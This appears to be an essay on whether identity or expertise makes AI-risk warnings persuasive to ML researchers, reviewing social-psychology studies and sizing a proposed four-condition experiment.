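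Identity and expertise are hard to separate cleanly, because an experimenter can give two speakers the same credentials but can't make an audience see them as equally expert. In Barnum and Markovsky's study, admirers of Klee rated a partner who shared their taste in painting as better at judging coloured patterns. If ML researchers rate a colleague as more expert than an outsider who has read the same papers, part of what looks like deference to expertise is an effect of identity.

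Kahan's participants have a reasonable defence, because someone with good grounds for thinking a risk is low can fairly take a scientist's alarm as a sign of poor judgement. But people do this too readily. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research in which people assessed investments and watched others do the same. They gave others considerable credit for correct judgements they had agreed with and almost none for those they had disagreed with.

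Marks and colleagues then tested whether agreement on one subject affects how people judge competence on another, where the defence would not apply. American participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and, between shapes, gave their views on political statements. After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four computer programs presented as other people. On the shapes, they also learned who had been right. Later they sorted new shapes, knowing that their bonus depended on their performance, and for each shape chose which of two of these supposed people to consult.

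| The adviser | Agreed with the participant on politics | Right about the shapes | Share of choices | Competence at the shapes, as rated out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 80% | 80% | 33% | 75 |
| Like-minded and guessing | 80% | 50% | 30% | 69 |
| Opposed and accurate | 20% | 80% | 24% | 63 |
| Opposed and guessing | 20% | 50% | 13% | 56 |

Participants with no preference would have chosen each adviser 25% of the time. Instead, they more often consulted the like-minded adviser who was guessing than the political opponent who was usually right, and they thought the guesser was better at the task. Their ratings of advisers' political agreement and skill at the shape task were correlated at 0.37, although the two were unrelated.

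The advisers differed by 60 points in how often they agreed with participants on politics but by only 30 points in how often they were right, so the gaps in the table don't mean that people care twice as much about politics as about accuracy. Each participant also saw only 20 of each adviser's answers about shapes before choosing. For the second stage, Marks and colleagues kept only the 97 of 154 participants who could say correctly which advisers were most similar to them, so the result may be weaker among people who pay less attention to politics. Still, participants could earn money by consulting the right person and had direct evidence about who that was.

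This is discouraging for a rationalist who wants to impress ML researchers with a good forecasting record. Some of them might attribute the record to luck because they disagree with her about other things.

### The same speaker with and without a white coat

Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, varied a speaker's expertise and almost nothing else. They recruited 2,893 Black and White American men without a college education who had not yet had that winter's flu vaccine, and showed them a 40-second video recommending it. In one comparison, designed for Black viewers, five Black actors each recorded the script twice, once in a laboratory coat and stethoscope and once in a white short-sleeved shirt.

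Viewers rated the men in shirts 0.54 standard deviations lower on how qualified and trustworthy they were to give medical advice. But viewers remembered more of what these men said, and were 8.8 percentage points more willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine, which the video had not mentioned. They were also 15 percentage points more likely to report weeks later that they or someone in their household had had the flu vaccine, though many viewers had dropped out by then. The men in shirts did best with viewers who had never had a flu vaccine.

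So a speaker rated lower on every measure of expertise can still persuade more people, at least among people who distrust the experts. The researchers attribute this to social distance between doctors and the men they were addressing. But the coat affected more than perceived expertise. In a separate survey, people rated the actors in shirts as 1.7 standard deviations less educated, and also as younger and less attractive. Taking off the coat made an actor seem both less expert and more like the viewer, so the experiment measures only the net effect of the two changes.

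Voters who distrust technology companies may be more willing to listen to AI warnings from a nurse or an electrician than from Yoshua Bengio. ML researchers probably would not be, because few of them distrust technical training.

### Is it rational to defer to insiders?

If ML researchers know more about AI than outsiders do, they may be right to trust one another more, in which case the in-group advantage would not be a bias. Spears argues that it is rational to defer to a group on subjects where it has expertise. An ML researcher has read the papers, trained models and seen them fail. When she says that a safety method does not work, a colleague has good reason to take her word over a philosopher's.

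The main objection is that building AI systems and forecasting a catastrophe require different skills. An engine designer may be no better than anyone else at predicting how many people will die on the roads in 2050. Hinton backed neural networks for decades when most of the field had given up on them, so his technical judgement was far better than most people's. But it didn't carry over to predicting how a profession would respond to the technology. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, yet radiologists are still in demand.

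Surveys of the field also give reason for doubt. In Grace's 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would do so for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the gap of nearly 70 years is hard to justify and suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the future.

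Evidence from other fields is mixed. Alsan and Eichmeyer cite a 2018 study by DellaVigna and Pope, in which non-experts were about as good as academic experts at predicting which of several interventions would work best. Superforecasters, people who have done well at forecasting world events a year or so ahead, are mostly generalists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the specialists. This gap doesn't show that the specialists were wrong, because nobody has a track record on extinction and the superforecasters earned theirs on questions that could be settled in a few months.

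The objection does not favour the outside safety community either. Rationalists have taken more interest in forecasting than most ML researchers have, but that is a reason to look at an individual's forecasting record, not to trust the movement.

Whether deference is reasonable depends on the part of the argument. A warning of catastrophe usually rests on claims about how quickly AI will improve, whether training can give a system goals its developers did not intend, whether they would notice, and how companies and governments would respond. An ML researcher's expertise is directly relevant to the claim about training and goals, somewhat relevant to the speed of improvement, and hardly relevant to how governments would respond. A colleague could reasonably accept Bengio's account of how models learn and look elsewhere for a forecast of what politicians will do.

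Researchers also can't settle a question by deference when equally honoured insiders, such as Bengio and LeCun, disagree. A researcher who wants to defer to the best-qualified person still has to choose between them on some other basis. If she doesn't judge their arguments, she may choose the one who thinks more like her.

### The missing study

No experiment has given ML researchers the same warning while varying the author's identity and expertise separately. An experiment could do this by attributing the warning to four different authors, one for each combination of in-group or out-group identity and high or low expertise.

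| | Has studied how AI could cause a catastrophe | Has not |
|---|---|---|
| **ML researcher** | Publishes ML papers and has worked for ten years on how AI systems could escape control | Publishes ML papers on image compression |
| **Outsider** | Risk analyst who has worked for ten years on how AI systems could escape control | Risk analyst who works on flood defences |

Each participant would read one text with one of these descriptions attached, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say which safety measures they support. All four authors should have posts of similar rank, to keep status constant. Neither outsider should have ties to effective altruism, since the movement's reputation would add another difference. A fifth version could test the effect of those ties separately.

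Using one text keeps the style constant, but that style may not suit every author. A warning full of equations would look odd coming from an analyst of flood defences, as would a philosophical essay from the image researcher. Experimenters could prepare a technical version and a plainer one and use each with all four authors. They should also use several authors of each kind, as Alsan and Eichmeyer used several actors, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's biography.

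Participants should answer anonymously, because Martin found that out-group minorities could be as influential as in-group ones when people responded in private. A second group of researchers, who do not read the warning, should rate how expert each author seems and how much they regard the author as a colleague. If they think the image researcher knows as much about catastrophe as the risk analyst who has studied it for a decade, the descriptions have failed to separate identity from expertise. Kahan's results suggest that this could easily happen. The experiment would then still show how much more persuasive a warning is when it comes from an ML researcher, but not how much of that effect comes from shared identity and how much from an assumption that ML researchers know best.

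### How many researchers it would take

Pooled evidence on in-group dissenters suggests an advantage of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, so the study should be able to detect 0.2. To have an 80% chance of doing so, at the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the size of the difference. For *d* = 0.2 this gives about 392. Half of all participants would read an insider and half an outsider, so the study would need 784 people, with 196 for each of the four authors. The same 784 would also reveal an effect of expertise as large as 0.2, since half of them would read an author who has studied catastrophe and half an author who has not.

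Testing whether the effects of shared identity and expertise depend on each other takes many more participants. Some sociologists treat shared membership as one more sign of competence, which adds to the others. Researchers who start from self-categorization theory expect a speaker's expertise to count for more once the audience sees her as one of its own. Suppose that being an ML researcher gives an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations to authors who have studied catastrophe and none to those who have not. To detect this, the experimenters must compare the insider's advantage among authors who have studied catastrophe with the advantage among those who have not. That comparison contains the random error of four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants, so the study would need about 784 people for each of the four authors, or 3,136 in all.

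A sample of 3,136 is possible, because Grace's 2023 survey came close to it. About 15% of the people she invited took part, and at that rate the study would need about 21,000 invitations. In Field's experiment, only about 8% of the people he invited got as far as reading a text, which would raise the number to about 39,000. Paying participants $50 each would alone cost about $157,000. To measure delayed influence, the study would have to start with more than 5,200 people if 60% came back for a second questionnaire a month later.

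Experimenters could ask for people's opinions both before and after they read the text. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, the study would need only about half as many people, roughly 1,600. But someone who has just put the chance of catastrophe at 2% may be reluctant to say 5% ten minutes later. Asking the first questions some weeks earlier might reduce this problem, though some people would drop out in between.

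Researchers who answer emails about AI risk may be unusually interested in it or annoyed by it. One reader of Gates and Burns's pilot suggested a standing panel of paid participants. This would make recruitment easier, but the panel's members would soon know more about the subject than their colleagues.

The field is also small enough that an ML researcher can look up a supposed colleague in seconds. If two people in the same laboratory find that they received the same text under different names, their responses are no longer usable, and perhaps neither are those of anyone they tell. Leaving out the names would make this less likely but would also make the warning less realistic. A better solution might be to have real people of each kind write the warning together, and tell each participant truthfully about only one of its authors.

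The study with 784 participants is the sensible one to run first. It would need about 5,200 invitations at Grace's response rate and would estimate the insiders' advantage to within about 0.14 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a modest advantage of 0.3 from the 0.8 that "far more" implies, but not to show whether identity and expertise depend on each other.
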